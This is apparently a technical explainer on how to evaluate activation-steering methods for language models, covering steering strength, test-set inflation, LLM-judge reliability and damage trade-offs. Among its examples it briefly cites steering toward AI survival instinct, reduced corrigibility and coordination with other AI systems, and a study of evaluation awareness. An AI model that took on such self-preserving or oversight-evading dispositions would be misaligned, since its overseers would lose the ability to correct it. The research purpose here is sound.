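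Raw strengths vary widely in published work. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of grammatical tense, effective strengths were 5 to 25 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 to 250 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best strength also tended to be higher in deeper layers, where activations were longer. *Playing Devil's Advocate* used strengths up to 500 for Qwen and up to 5,000 for Gemma, also because of differences in activation length.

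*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports strengths of 8 to 14 for SAE features in Llama and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma. It attributes the difference mainly to how the two SAEs scale their feature directions. But its formula divides each direction by its own length, so the scaling can't affect the size of the edit. A more likely reason is that Gemma's activation vectors are longer.

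Even two copies of one model can need different raw strengths. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) steered a Qwen model compressed to 4 bits per weight. Activations at layer 10 had a typical length of about 430, compared with about 50 without compression. A strength of 60 in the compressed model and 7 in the uncompressed one both give a relative strength of 0.14. Using 60 in the uncompressed model would give a relative strength of 1.2, making the added vector longer than the activation.

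A paper should state exactly how it computes the ratio of the added vector's length to the activation's length. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the added vector is a fixed fraction of each token's own activation length, so its size changes from token to token. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses 4%, 8% or 12% of the median activation length at each of six layers, so its 8% setting is a larger total edit than 8% at one layer. Methods that rotate activations have an angle instead of a strength, and no formula converts one to the other. The fair way to compare them with methods that add a vector is to give each method the same number of settings, ranging from almost no effect to clearly damaged text.

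Relative strength helps you choose a sensible range of strengths to try at each layer and interpret other people's results. Two methods with the same relative strength can still have different effects, so each method needs its own search.

The search also has to score the target at every strength, because a larger strength doesn't always give more of the same behaviour. In an extreme case, Hewitt trained one direction in November 2026 to steer for a different task at each of four strengths, so the strength selects the task instead of setting its intensity. This is a reason not to guess the effect of an untested strength from nearby strengths, at least for trained vectors. If a vector produces the bridge at strengths of 4 and 12, a researcher should still test 8 before using it.

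### How much an oracle score inflates a result

Suppose 14 strengths are in fact equally good for some target, and a researcher scores 10 responses at each. Single responses vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the 0-to-2 scale. The average of 10 responses then has a standard error of

0.6 / √10 = 0.19

Some of the 14 averages will be too high and others too low, and reporting the highest one selects an error in the method's favour. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 14 averages exceeds the true value by about 1.70 standard errors on average:

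1.70 × 0.19 = 0.32

The method gains 0.32 points from a choice between settings that don't differ at all.

In practice the errors are correlated, because the researcher asks the same questions at every strength. An easy question raises all 14 averages together, so it doesn't affect which one is highest. If the averages have a correlation of 0.75, only a quarter of their variance is specific to one strength. The standard deviation of that part is half the full standard deviation (√0.25 = 0.5), so the inflation is also halved, to 0.16.

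| Settings tried | Highest average exceeds the truth by | Inflation, independent | Inflation, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard errors | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 14 | 1.70 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 56 (14 strengths at 4 layers) | 2.29 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Choosing layer and strength on the test set inflates a method's score more when the method has more settings to try, and it doesn't inflate the score of a single fixed prompt. This can matter when methods score close together, as DiffMean and SAEs do in the AxBench averages, where they are only 0.07 apart.

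Averaging over many targets doesn't remove the inflation if each target gets its own strength. Each score is too high by 0.16 on average, so the mean over 500 targets is too high by the same amount, and adding more targets reduces only its random error.

Choosing one strength for all the targets nearly solves the problem. Each candidate's average is then taken over 5,000 responses and has a standard error of 0.0085, so the inflation is at most about 0.014. Yang and colleagues chose strengths on the same instructions they used for scoring, but they chose only one per method, which is a much smaller problem than choosing one per target would have been. However, a shared strength may be too weak for some targets and too strong for others.

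In AxBench, Wu and colleagues avoided oracle scores by choosing each strength on half of the instructions and reporting scores on the other half. Bao and colleagues computed both oracle and held-out scores for vectors trained in the usual way. They also trained similar vectors whose strength is learned along with the direction, so no strength has to be chosen afterwards.

| Training objective and model | Chosen strength, held-out | Chosen strength, oracle | Learned strength |
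|---|---|---|---|
| RePS, Gemma-2 9B | 0.877 | 1.022 | 0.886 |
| RePS, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.947 | 1.138 | 0.982 |
| Language modelling, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.798 | 0.952 | 0.919 |

The oracle scores are 0.15 to 0.19 higher than the held-out scores, close to the calculated 0.16. Inflation explains only part of this gap, because choosing the strength from five instructions is less reliable than choosing it from ten, which lowers the held-out score a little.

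In all three rows, the winning method depends on the type of score. Learning the strength scores higher than the held-out scores but lower than the oracle scores. On the Qwen model, RePS's oracle score is above prompting's score of 1.060, but its held-out score is below it.

The inflation from choosing settings on the test set can also be small. *GateWatch* (2026), a study of classifiers that monitor language models, first chose one setting per method by test accuracy and later repeated the choice on separate validation data. Each method's average accuracy over 24 tasks fell by 0 to 1.4 percentage points. The paper describes the order of the methods as unchanged, which is true of the five best, but the three weakest were within about a point of each other and their order reversed.

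### The same method with different splits

A held-out score still depends on which questions fall in which half. Bao and colleagues found this in May 2026 when they repeated the RePS test on Gemma-2 9B, splitting each target's ten instructions at random. The held-out score could range from 0.831 to 0.906. Over ten random seeds, it averaged 0.877, with a standard deviation of 0.021.

That range of 0.075 is wider than many reported improvements, and it includes the 0.892 that Wu, Yu and colleagues originally published for this method. Learning the strength gave a score of 0.886, slightly below the published score but slightly above the average of the repeated test. Neither difference is large enough to show whether learning the strength made the vector better or worse.

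Reducing this source of luck takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already answered every instruction at every strength. A researcher can choose the strength on half of the instructions, score it only on the other half, swap the halves, and repeat this for 100 random splits. The average score then depends little on any one split, though it is still based on only ten instructions.

More questions help with both problems. With five responses per strength, the standard error is 0.27, so a strength that is truly 0.2 points worse will often score higher. With the 50 questions suggested for the bridge task, the standard error falls to 0.085. Using that many questions would be hard for AxBench, which has 500 targets, but it is practical for a study of one target.

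### Choosing a strength under a limit on damage

The strength with the highest target score may do too much damage to the model's other abilities. One solution is to set a limit on that damage and choose the setting with the largest effect within it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* compared 33 combinations of layers and strength for each direction and, among those that lowered accuracy on 200 questions by no more than 5 points, kept the one with the largest effect. But a setting can pass a limit like this by luck.

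In *How Far Can You Steer?*, a November 2026 study of CAA, Deepanshu Raj tested how often that happens. The study covers four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Raj split the questions for each behaviour into three sets. Sycophancy had 900 questions for building the vector, 300 for validation and 300 for the final test, while corrigibility had only 204, 68 and 68.

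The procedure had four steps:

1. Build a CAA vector at every layer.
2. Choose the layer by its effect on the validation questions. A quick scan of all layers narrowed the search to nine, and Raj tried strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 at each.
3. At that layer, find the strength with the largest effect that keeps the loss within a limit on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (likely continuations of a text). The limit was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to stay within it on all three benchmarks. If no strength qualified, the model stayed unsteered.
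4. Freeze the layer and strength, then test both the behaviour and the benchmarks on new questions.

A setting passed if it still had a clear effect on the behaviour and met the limit on every benchmark. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more or less of the behaviour) make 56 cases per limit.

| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable strength in step 3 | Survived on new questions | Survivors as a share of all 56 cases |
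|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) | 77% |

Over all 109 distinct settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions. The validation result was barely inflated, probably because Raj used 68 to 300 validation questions instead of five and measured answer probabilities instead of judging sampled text.

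The limits on damage held much less often. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on the behaviour, but only nine still met the limit on the benchmarks. Four of Mistral's five settings met it, but none of Llama 2's three did.

This doesn't prove that the other settings did real damage. Suppose steering changes whether an answer is correct on 6% of 1,500 questions, half of them for the better. The true loss is zero, but the standard error is about 0.6 points, so the confidence interval typically reaches about 1.2 points below zero and the setting fails. Settings that pass such a strict limit in step 3 often do so by luck, which doesn't carry over to new questions. Raj also warns that the low survival rate may partly reflect cautious confidence intervals. Showing that the loss is below 1 point requires many more than 1,500 benchmark questions.

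Another limitation is that Raj chose the layer only for its effect on behaviour, and so could have missed a layer with a slightly weaker effect and much less damage. The chosen layers were 11 to 16 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models but 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5, so copying a layer number from one model to another is risky.

The random, shuffled and KL-matched controls had an average effect close to zero, against 0.124 for CAA. But a random direction is as likely to reduce the behaviour as to increase it, so large effects could cancel out in the average. Comparing CAA with the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls is more useful, because it tests whether CAA beat nearly all of them. CAA passed this test in 105 of 109 cases for random directions, 92 for KL-matched directions and 79 for shuffled labels. On Llama 3.1, it passed against the shuffled controls in only 17 of 32 cases.

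The 3-point limit covered only three benchmarks, and the settings chosen under it still worsened results on other tests. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, though the loss was clear in only 14 of the 56 cases because each case used just 64 problems. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6% on Wikipedia articles and tended to rise more at higher relative strengths.

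The vectors also transferred unevenly to other kinds of question. Sycophancy vectors built from questions about language research shifted answers to political questions in the intended direction in most cases, and vice versa. But where the effect was clear on the original subject, the median case kept only 46.5% of that effect on the other subject. Hallucination vectors transferred better, working as intended on a separate set of factual questions in seven of eight cases.

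The differences were largest when the models wrote free text. Raj used 24 prompts per behaviour, and an LLM judge rated each answer from 0 to 4 without knowing which model or setting had produced it.

| Behaviour | Steered towards less | Unsteered | Steered towards more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

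Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering towards more refusal slightly reduced refusal, and hallucination rose whichever way Raj steered. In 12 of the 288 groups of three answers, all from Llama 3.1, at least one answer had not ended after 4,096 tokens, so Raj left these groups out. A multiple-choice test can't reveal this kind of failure. The bridge task's final test uses written answers, so the questions used to choose the layer and strength should ask for them too.

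### Cheaper searches

A full search over layers and strengths takes many runs for every method. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to rank the layers for DiffMean before steering, using the activations the researcher has already recorded to build the vector.

The idea is to draw a line through the mean of the positive activations and the mean of the negative ones, and see how well the two groups separate along it. A layer's score, d′, is

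d′ = distance between the two means / typical spread within a group

Hundia and colleagues scale the line so that the means lie at +1 and −1, which makes the distance between them 2 at every layer. If the spread is 0.65, d′ is 2/0.65, or about 3.1. If the groups overlap more and the spread is 2, d′ is only 1.

The experiment covered five of the CAA behaviours on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. A full search, which tries five strengths at each of 22 layers, takes 110 runs. Searching only the layer with the highest d′ takes five runs, and searching the top three takes 15. The table shows how much of the full search's improvement each shortcut kept in the median case.

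| Where the activations come from | Top layer (5 runs) | Top three layers (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, at the answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, averaged over the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, just before the answer starts | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, at the last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

For free text, they dropped any setting that produced more than a few unreadable answers out of 32, because a judge may mislabel nonsense as hallucination.

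The shortcut did poorly in some cases, which the medians don't show. For multiple-choice hallucination on Gemma-2 9B, the full search raised the rate of matching answers from 0.32 to 0.96, while searching only the top three layers raised it to 0.76. For survival instinct in free text on Llama 3.1, with activations averaged over the answer, the full search raised the score from 0.23 to 0.76, and the shortcut raised it to 0.50. The test sets had only 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 written answers, so individual figures like these are uncertain.

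Bao and colleagues instead learn the strength during training, so they don't have to search over strengths. Training starts from a fairly large strength and changes it faster than the direction. However, the training settings need more tuning, which takes up to 768 extra runs per layer.

Bao and colleagues estimate that this saves time after about 55 vectors, since 768 divided by 14 strengths is roughly 55. The estimate assumes that a training run takes no longer than testing one strength. But training one vector takes 1.5 to 8 minutes on the smaller Gemma-2 model, while testing a strength requires generating and rating only ten short answers, so the break-even number is probably much higher. For the bridge alone, the ordinary search over 14 strengths takes less time.

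Either shortcut can make a comparison unfair if only one method benefits. Hundia and colleagues tested d′ only on DiffMean, and the best layer for DiffMean may be a poor one for a trained vector or an SAE feature. A researcher with a limited budget could use d′ to choose three layers for DiffMean and a quick trial on the validation questions to choose three for each of the other methods. The trial runs would then count as part of each method's search.

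## Scoring whether steering worked

A search over layers and strengths picks the setting that scores highest. If answers that praise the bridge and ignore the coffee stain score well, the search will pick a strength that produces them, even if the researcher keeps the test questions separate.

### Three kinds of score

The score that takes the least compute is the probability of an answer letter. The researcher asks a question with two lettered answers, one of which shows the behaviour, and records the probability the model gives to that answer's letter. This takes one pass through the model and no judge. Accuracy is a coarser version that counts a success whenever that letter is the more probable of the two. A rise in its probability from 0.30 to 0.45 therefore doesn't change accuracy, but a smaller rise from 0.48 to 0.52 does.

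Steering methods can rank differently on accuracy and average probability. When Im and Li steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards coordinating with other AI systems, the linear classifier had higher accuracy than the first principal component (52% to 48%) but lower average probability (41.7% to 46.7%). For wealth seeking, the classifier had higher average probability but lower accuracy.

Another option is the likelihood of a whole response. The researcher prepares two responses to an open question, one with the behaviour and one without, and measures how probable each is with and without steering. The log-likelihood is a sum over the response's tokens:

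log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

A three-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a log-likelihood of −4.6. If steering raises the last probability to 0.2, the log-likelihood rises to −3.9. Every extra token lowers the log-likelihood, so the two responses being compared should be about equally long. This score covers full sentences, but the model might never write either response.

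The remaining option is to let the model write and have a person or an LLM judge rate each answer alone or compare two answers. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, steered answers about climate towards values such as social justice. They chose comparisons because ratings of single answers barely changed when the emphasis shifted.

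| Score | What it measures on the bridge task | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | Whether the model picks the option that mentions the bridge | How the model writes |
| Response likelihood | Whether a prepared answer with the bridge becomes more probable | Answers nobody prepared |
| Rated free text | Whether the model's own answer mentions the bridge, deals with the stain and reads well | Whatever the judge gets wrong |

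The bridge task is about written answers, so its main score has to come from free text. The other two are useful for quick checks along the way.

### Earlier claims under stricter tests

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, set out four requirements for a reliable evaluation:

1. It tests open-ended generation, in a setting close to the intended use.
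2. It takes account of the model's confidence in its tokens as well as the text it happens to produce.
3. It allows comparison between different behaviours.
4. It compares the steered model with the unsteered one, especially where the unsteered model doesn't already show the behaviour.

A CAA vector for corrigibility shows why the first requirement matters. The steered model authorized a change to its programming that would make its tone more formal when it had to choose between two lettered answers, but when asked the same question without the letters, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization". CAA builds its vectors from lettered answers, which may partly explain why they work better in that format.

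The second requirement comes from a test of myopia, a preference for immediate reward. The model had to finish a sentence about taking a new car now or a better one in a year. Steering toward myopia looked like it had failed, because the steered model's answer was to wait. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39 as the next word, so another sample could easily have gone the other way. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most probable words. A researcher who rates free text can detect this kind of shift by sampling several answers to each question.

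Pres and colleagues then used response likelihood to retest two methods, CAA and inference-time intervention (ITI), on Llama 2 7B Chat. ITI edits selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. For each of 50 open questions, GPT-4 wrote one response with the behaviour and one without it. The table covers the hardest quarter of the responses, meaning the target responses with the lowest likelihood under the unsteered model and the opposite responses with the highest. The values are rescaled log-likelihoods, so only their relative size matters.

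| Vector | Rise in target responses | Fall in opposite responses |
|---|---|---|
| ITI, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, less hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, more hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CAA, corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, myopia | −0.02 | 0.05 |

ITI made the target responses more likely and the opposite responses less likely. The corrigibility and myopia vectors made the opposite responses less likely without making the target responses more likely. A score based only on the gap between the two would show a gain of 0.03 for the myopia vector, even though myopic responses became less likely. Suppression alone may still be enough for some tasks, such as reducing toxic language.

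The retest's results differ greatly from the multiple-choice results, in which Im and Li's CAA vector for corrigibility reached 90% accuracy on the same model at the same layer. But the retest isn't conclusive either. It used one fixed strength for CAA and only 50 questions per dataset, and it only partly meets the first requirement, because the questions are open-ended but GPT-4 wrote the answers.

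Im and Li tested both formats in 2025. On multiple choice, the mean difference that CAA uses ranked first for all seven behaviours, by both accuracy and probability. For free text, they had GPT-4 rate how well each answer matched the target behaviour, and they report that the mean difference did best on most tasks across the two formats. The best of four vectors can still be weak, so this result is compatible with the retest. GPT-4 rated only the behaviour, so a response could score well without answering the question.

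Both studies used a model from 2023, but the gap between formats has since been found in newer models. For example, in Raj's November 2026 study of CAA, only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions in free text. Many papers now rate free text as AxBench does, so the rating rule and the judge are the main sources of doubt.

### The AxBench score

In AxBench, the judge gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. The concept rating c covers how well the answer includes the target, the instruction rating i whether it relates to the question, and the fluency rating f how well it reads. Wu and colleagues combine them with the harmonic mean:

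score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any rating is 0

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. The order of the ratings doesn't matter, so an answer can get only five scores:

| Ratings, in any order | Score |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| any 0 | 0 |

Jørgensen and Hansen give examples of rated answers. When the model was steered towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The answer got 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. When the model was steered towards China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended the Forbidden City. That answer got 2 for concept but 0 for instruction, so its overall score was 0.

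The rule makes the difference between 0 and 1 matter much more than the difference between 1 and 2. If the other two ratings are 2, raising the concept rating from 0 to 1 adds 1.5 to the score, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.5. Averaging the scores also hides how many answers failed. An average of 0.75 could mean that half the answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0, or that three quarters scored 1 and the rest scored 0. A paper should therefore also report the share of answers that scored above zero and the average of each of the three ratings.

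The order of averaging also matters, as it did in the dispute over sparse autoencoders. Two answers rated (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2) average 0 if the researcher takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings separately. If the researcher averages the ratings across answers before taking the harmonic mean, the score is 1.2, so a method that never produced a good answer gets a good score.

This difference affects published results. *METASTEER* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trains one set of adapters (small additions to a model's weights) to handle many targets. It reports a total of 1.52 on AxBench for Gemma-2 9B, against 1.24 for prompting. All twelve of its AxBench totals match the harmonic mean of the average ratings, apart from rounding. For example, prompting has average ratings of 1.03, 1.80 and 1.12, which give 1.24. Wu and colleagues score each answer before averaging and got about 1.07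 for prompting on the same model. The two *METASTEER* totals can be compared with each other, but not with the original AxBench table.

### How far to trust the judge

Researchers can check an LLM judge by comparing its ratings with people's or with another judge's. One measure is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. Correlation ignores constant differences, so a judge that rated every answer slightly too high could still correlate well with people's ratings.

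Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how often two raters give the same verdict, beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges compare steered answers with unsteered ones, and each prefers the steered answer half the time. They would agree in 50% of cases by chance. If they actually agree in 70%, κ is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

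Pan and colleagues had DeepSeek-Chat compare a steered answer with an unsteered one and pick the one that put more emphasis on a given value. It judged each pair three times, with the answers in random order, and the majority decided. A method's score is the percentage of comparisons its answers win on the target value minus the percentage they win on the other values. When GPT-4o judged as well, the best method scored 15.25 points with one judge and 15.42 with the other, but the judges' agreement on individual comparisons was only κ = 0.393.

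Both findings can be true because unrelated errors tend to cancel over hundreds of comparisons. Shared errors, such as a preference for longer answers, don't cancel, so the two judges can agree closely on the methods and both be wrong. The close match therefore rules out only mistakes peculiar to one judge.

Agreement also varies between methods. Jafari and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the same AxBench answers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and can handle more than two raters. These are some of the results for the smaller Gemma-2 model:

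| Method | Alpha |
|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.83 |
| LoReFT | 0.77 |
| DiffMean | 0.71 |
| Prompting | 0.65 |
| Training on preferences (DPO) | 0.33 |
| All methods pooled | 0.81 |

Agreement between judges is higher when all methods are pooled than for any single method except LoRA, probably because some methods are plainly better than others and judges easily agree on that. Jafari and colleagues suggest that the preference-trained model is harder to rate because it expresses its targets more subtly. One judge was consistently more lenient, including on the preference-trained model and on prompting, but the ranking of the methods stayed stable.

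They compared GPT-4o-mini with one human rater on 50 outputs and got an intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, of about 0.70. With so few outputs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8. A small disagreement can matter a lot, as in their example where the question was about drawers for clothes and the target was scientific terms related to research findings.

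| Answer from | Judge's ratings (c, i, f) | Judge's score | Human's ratings (c, i, f) | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 |
| Training on preferences | 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 |

The raters differed by one step on two of the six ratings. The judge put the second answer 1.0 points ahead, and the human put it 0.3 ahead.

### Concept ratings that should not be zero

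Jørgensen and Hansen noticed that the judge sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to text that matched the target concept or came close to it. When steered towards "spain", the model wrote a code example with a comment and a message in Spanish. When steered towards "cavalry" and asked to make "The chicken is ready to eat" less ambiguous, it began with a horse that was ready to eat. When steered towards "training", it drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth.

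Jørgensen and Hansen list four such failures, but only the cavalry answer's total would have changed, from 0 to 1, if its concept rating had been 1. The other three also got 0 for fluency or instruction, so they would have scored 0 anyway. It's debatable whether a horse counts as cavalry, and the judge may have applied the label more strictly than Jørgensen and Hansen did.

One suggestion is to put rated examples in the judge's instructions, which AxBench doesn't do. In a small trial with Danish students, some of the students' ratings tended to be higher than GPT-4o-mini's. The trial found no clear evidence that the judge favours particular steering methods, but it was too small to settle the question.

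### Which humans

Narayanan (November 2026) showed in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that the choice of human raters can decide whether a judge passes. The test used 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. An open 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then rated the same summaries.

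| Compared ratings | Correlation across the four qualities |
|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Judge and crowdworkers | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.61 to 0.63 |

The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they were not answering at random. But their ratings depended mainly on the article. The system that wrote the summary explained only about 1% of the variation in their ratings, no more than expected by chance, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. Using a larger model as the judge didn't improve agreement with the crowdworkers either. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed at about 0.05 or below.

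The raters scored summaries rather than steered answers, and the two groups worked under different conditions. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause of the difference or claim that either group is right. Still, a claim that a judge agrees with humans means little unless the paper describes the human raters.

The same calculation works for steering. If the human ratings hardly depend on which method produced the answer, they can't be used to confirm a ranking of methods. A researcher should include unsteered answers and some steered strongly enough to clearly ruin the text. If even these two groups get similar ratings, the problem lies with the raters or their instructions.

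### Points that steering did not earn

Counting words is the easiest score to game. Pres and colleagues describe an earlier test that measured steering towards weddings by the frequency of nine words, such as "bride" and "honeymoon". A model can score well by repeating "bride". The method also doesn't suit a behaviour like corrigibility, which has no such list of words.

A judge can reward repetition too. One of Jørgensen and Hansen's models, steered towards posters and asked to review a symphony concert, praised the orchestra's "vibrant posters" and a programme of "bold orchestral posters". The judge gave it 1 on all three ratings, for a total of 1.0, which is higher than the average for prompting in the original AxBench table. In another case, the model was asked for names for a channel about applying to graduate school. It suggested names like "Jurassic Jigs", and the judge gave it full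 marks for following the instruction. For the bridge task, a simple check is to count how often each answer names the bridge and read the answers with the highest counts.

Tests with short outputs miss damage that starts late. Suppose steering gives the model a 0.1% chance, at each token, of falling into a loop it can't leave. About 12% of answers would break down within AxBench's 128 tokens, but 54% would within 768 tokens. Researchers should let answers finish, up to a generous limit, and report how many reach that limit.

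The same model can also write the training data and judge the results. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the steering prompts, and then rated the answers. LoRA and ReFT-r1 learn to imitate GPT-4o-mini's writing, while choosing an SAE feature by its label uses none of it. If GPT-4o-mini gives higher ratings to text like its own, the trained methods gain an advantage unrelated to steering. Jafari and colleagues raise this concern about steering research in general. The scores alone can't show how large the effect is, but judge models from other companies would help to reveal it.

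Finally, a judge may mistake a general change in the text for successful steering. Researchers can detect this by also asking the judge about targets they didn't steer towards. When Pan and colleagues used one method to steer a model towards social justice, its answers won 49.5% of comparisons on social justice and 54.9% on the other values, so steering changed the answers but not in the intended direction.

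### Validating a judge

A researcher should validate the judge on the same kind of answers it will score. For the bridge task, the procedure could go like this:

1. Fix the judge's model version and instructions. Define 0, 1 and 2 for each rating, with an example of each.
2. Test the judge on 40 invented answers with known ratings, ten for each of four outcomes: a success, an answer without the bridge, praise of the bridge that ignores the question, and word salad. If it gets more than two or three wrong, rewrite the instructions.
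3. Draw 200 real answers at random from each of the two methods whose ranking matters most, and 50 from each of the others. Remove the method names and shuffle the answers.
4. Have three people rate every answer without seeing one another's ratings. Report who they are and what instructions they had.
5. Compare the judge with the people, and the people with one another, separately for each rating and each method. Count how often the judge gave 0 where most people gave 1 or 2.
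6. Calculate the gap between the two main methods from the human ratings, and again from the judge's ratings of the same answers.
7. Have a second judge, from a different company, score everything again.

With five methods, this comes to 550 answers, or about nine hours of work for each rater at one minute per answer. If the researcher changes the judge's instructions after seeing the human ratings, the final check needs new answers.

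The table shows roughly how precise estimates are at different sample sizes, using 95% intervals. It assumes a true correlation of about 0.6 and a judge that gets one answer in ten wrong.

| Answers rated | Correlation of 0.6 | Error rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 | 4% to 21% |
| 200 | 0.50 to 0.68 | 7% to 15% |
| 400 | 0.53 to 0.66 | 7% to 13% |

Fifty answers are enough to spot a bad judge, but too few to tell a passable judge from a good one. Increasing the sample from 200 to 400 answers improves the estimate of the judge's quality only a little.

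A close contest between two methods needs more answers, because the danger is a judge that favours one of them. Suppose each answer simply passes or fails, and the judge and the human majority disagree on 20% of answers. The standard error of the judge's bias towards one method is then about

√0.2 × √(2/n)

where n is the number of answers from each method. With 50 answers each, this is 9 percentage points, so only a bias of about 18 points would stand out. With 200 each, a bias of about 9 points would. If the judge puts a new vector 6 points ahead of LoRA on the bridge task, even 200 answers per method can't rule out that the whole lead comes from the judge.

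## Measuring what steering damages

The judge's score doesn't measure damage to the model's abilities and safety. This damage tends to grow with steering strength, so a fair comparison also reports how much damage each method did to reach its score.

### Why one best score misleads

Suppose a researcher tests two hypothetical methods at three strengths each. Efficacy is the judge's rating of the target, from 0 to 2, and loss is the drop in accuracy on a math test, in percentage points.

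| | Low strength | Medium strength | High strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, efficacy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Method A, loss | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Method B, efficacy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Method B, loss | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Method A has a higher peak efficacy than method B, 1.5 compared with 1.2. But an operator who can accept a loss of at most 5 points can't use the setting where A reaches its peak. A's best remaining setting scores 1.0, so B is the better choice for this operator because it still scores 1.2. A paper that reported only peak efficacy would lead the operator to choose A.

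Plotting efficacy on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis shows both results at once. The unsteered model is at the origin, and a line joins each method's points in order of strength. Strength is on neither axis, so the plot can compare methods whose strengths are measured in different units. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. For example, A's medium setting dominates B's because it has the same efficacy and does less damage.

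B's win is also fragile. On a straight line between A's medium and high settings, A would reach about 1.14 at a loss of 5 points, only slightly below B. The two lines cross at a loss of about 4.6 points, and A passes B's peak of 1.2 at about 5.8, so B would be the better choice only for limits between those values. Real curves are rarely straight, so the researcher should run A at a few strengths between medium and high before choosing.

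For the bridge task, the procedure could go like this:

1. At every strength, run the bridge questions and the damage tests with the edit switched on. The damage tests cover arithmetic with written working, factual knowledge, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and harmless requests that it should answer.
2. Subtract each result from the unsteered model's result on the same questions.
3. Draw one plot per damage test, and end each curve at its peak efficacy. Beyond the peak, more strength only adds damage.
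4. Add the prompts and fine-tuned models. Each prompt is a single point, but several prompts, from "mention the bridge if it fits" to "mention it whatever the subject", give several points.

A few test items may conflict with the steering target. If a user asks for an answer of exactly four words, a model that has to mention the Golden Gate Bridge will probably fail, however it was steered. Such items belong in a separate count, because failing them doesn't mean the model has lost an ability.

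An operator who needs one final setting can then choose it under a limit on damage.

### SteerScope

SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, draws these curves for 23 methods, including two prompting baselines, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. The methods steer toward AxBench's 500 concepts, except full fine-tuning, which was run on only 20. As a null control, SteerScope computes DiffMean from randomly labelled examples.

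The benchmark has 15 metrics. One is AxBench's rating of the target, which measures efficacy. Eleven measure side effects:

| Area | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Written answers | fluency, relevance to the question |
| Abilities | MMLU (academic knowledge), SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH (its easiest problems), IFEval (instructions a program can check) |
| Safety and reliability | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), two measures of social bias, harmful requests answered, harmless requests refused |

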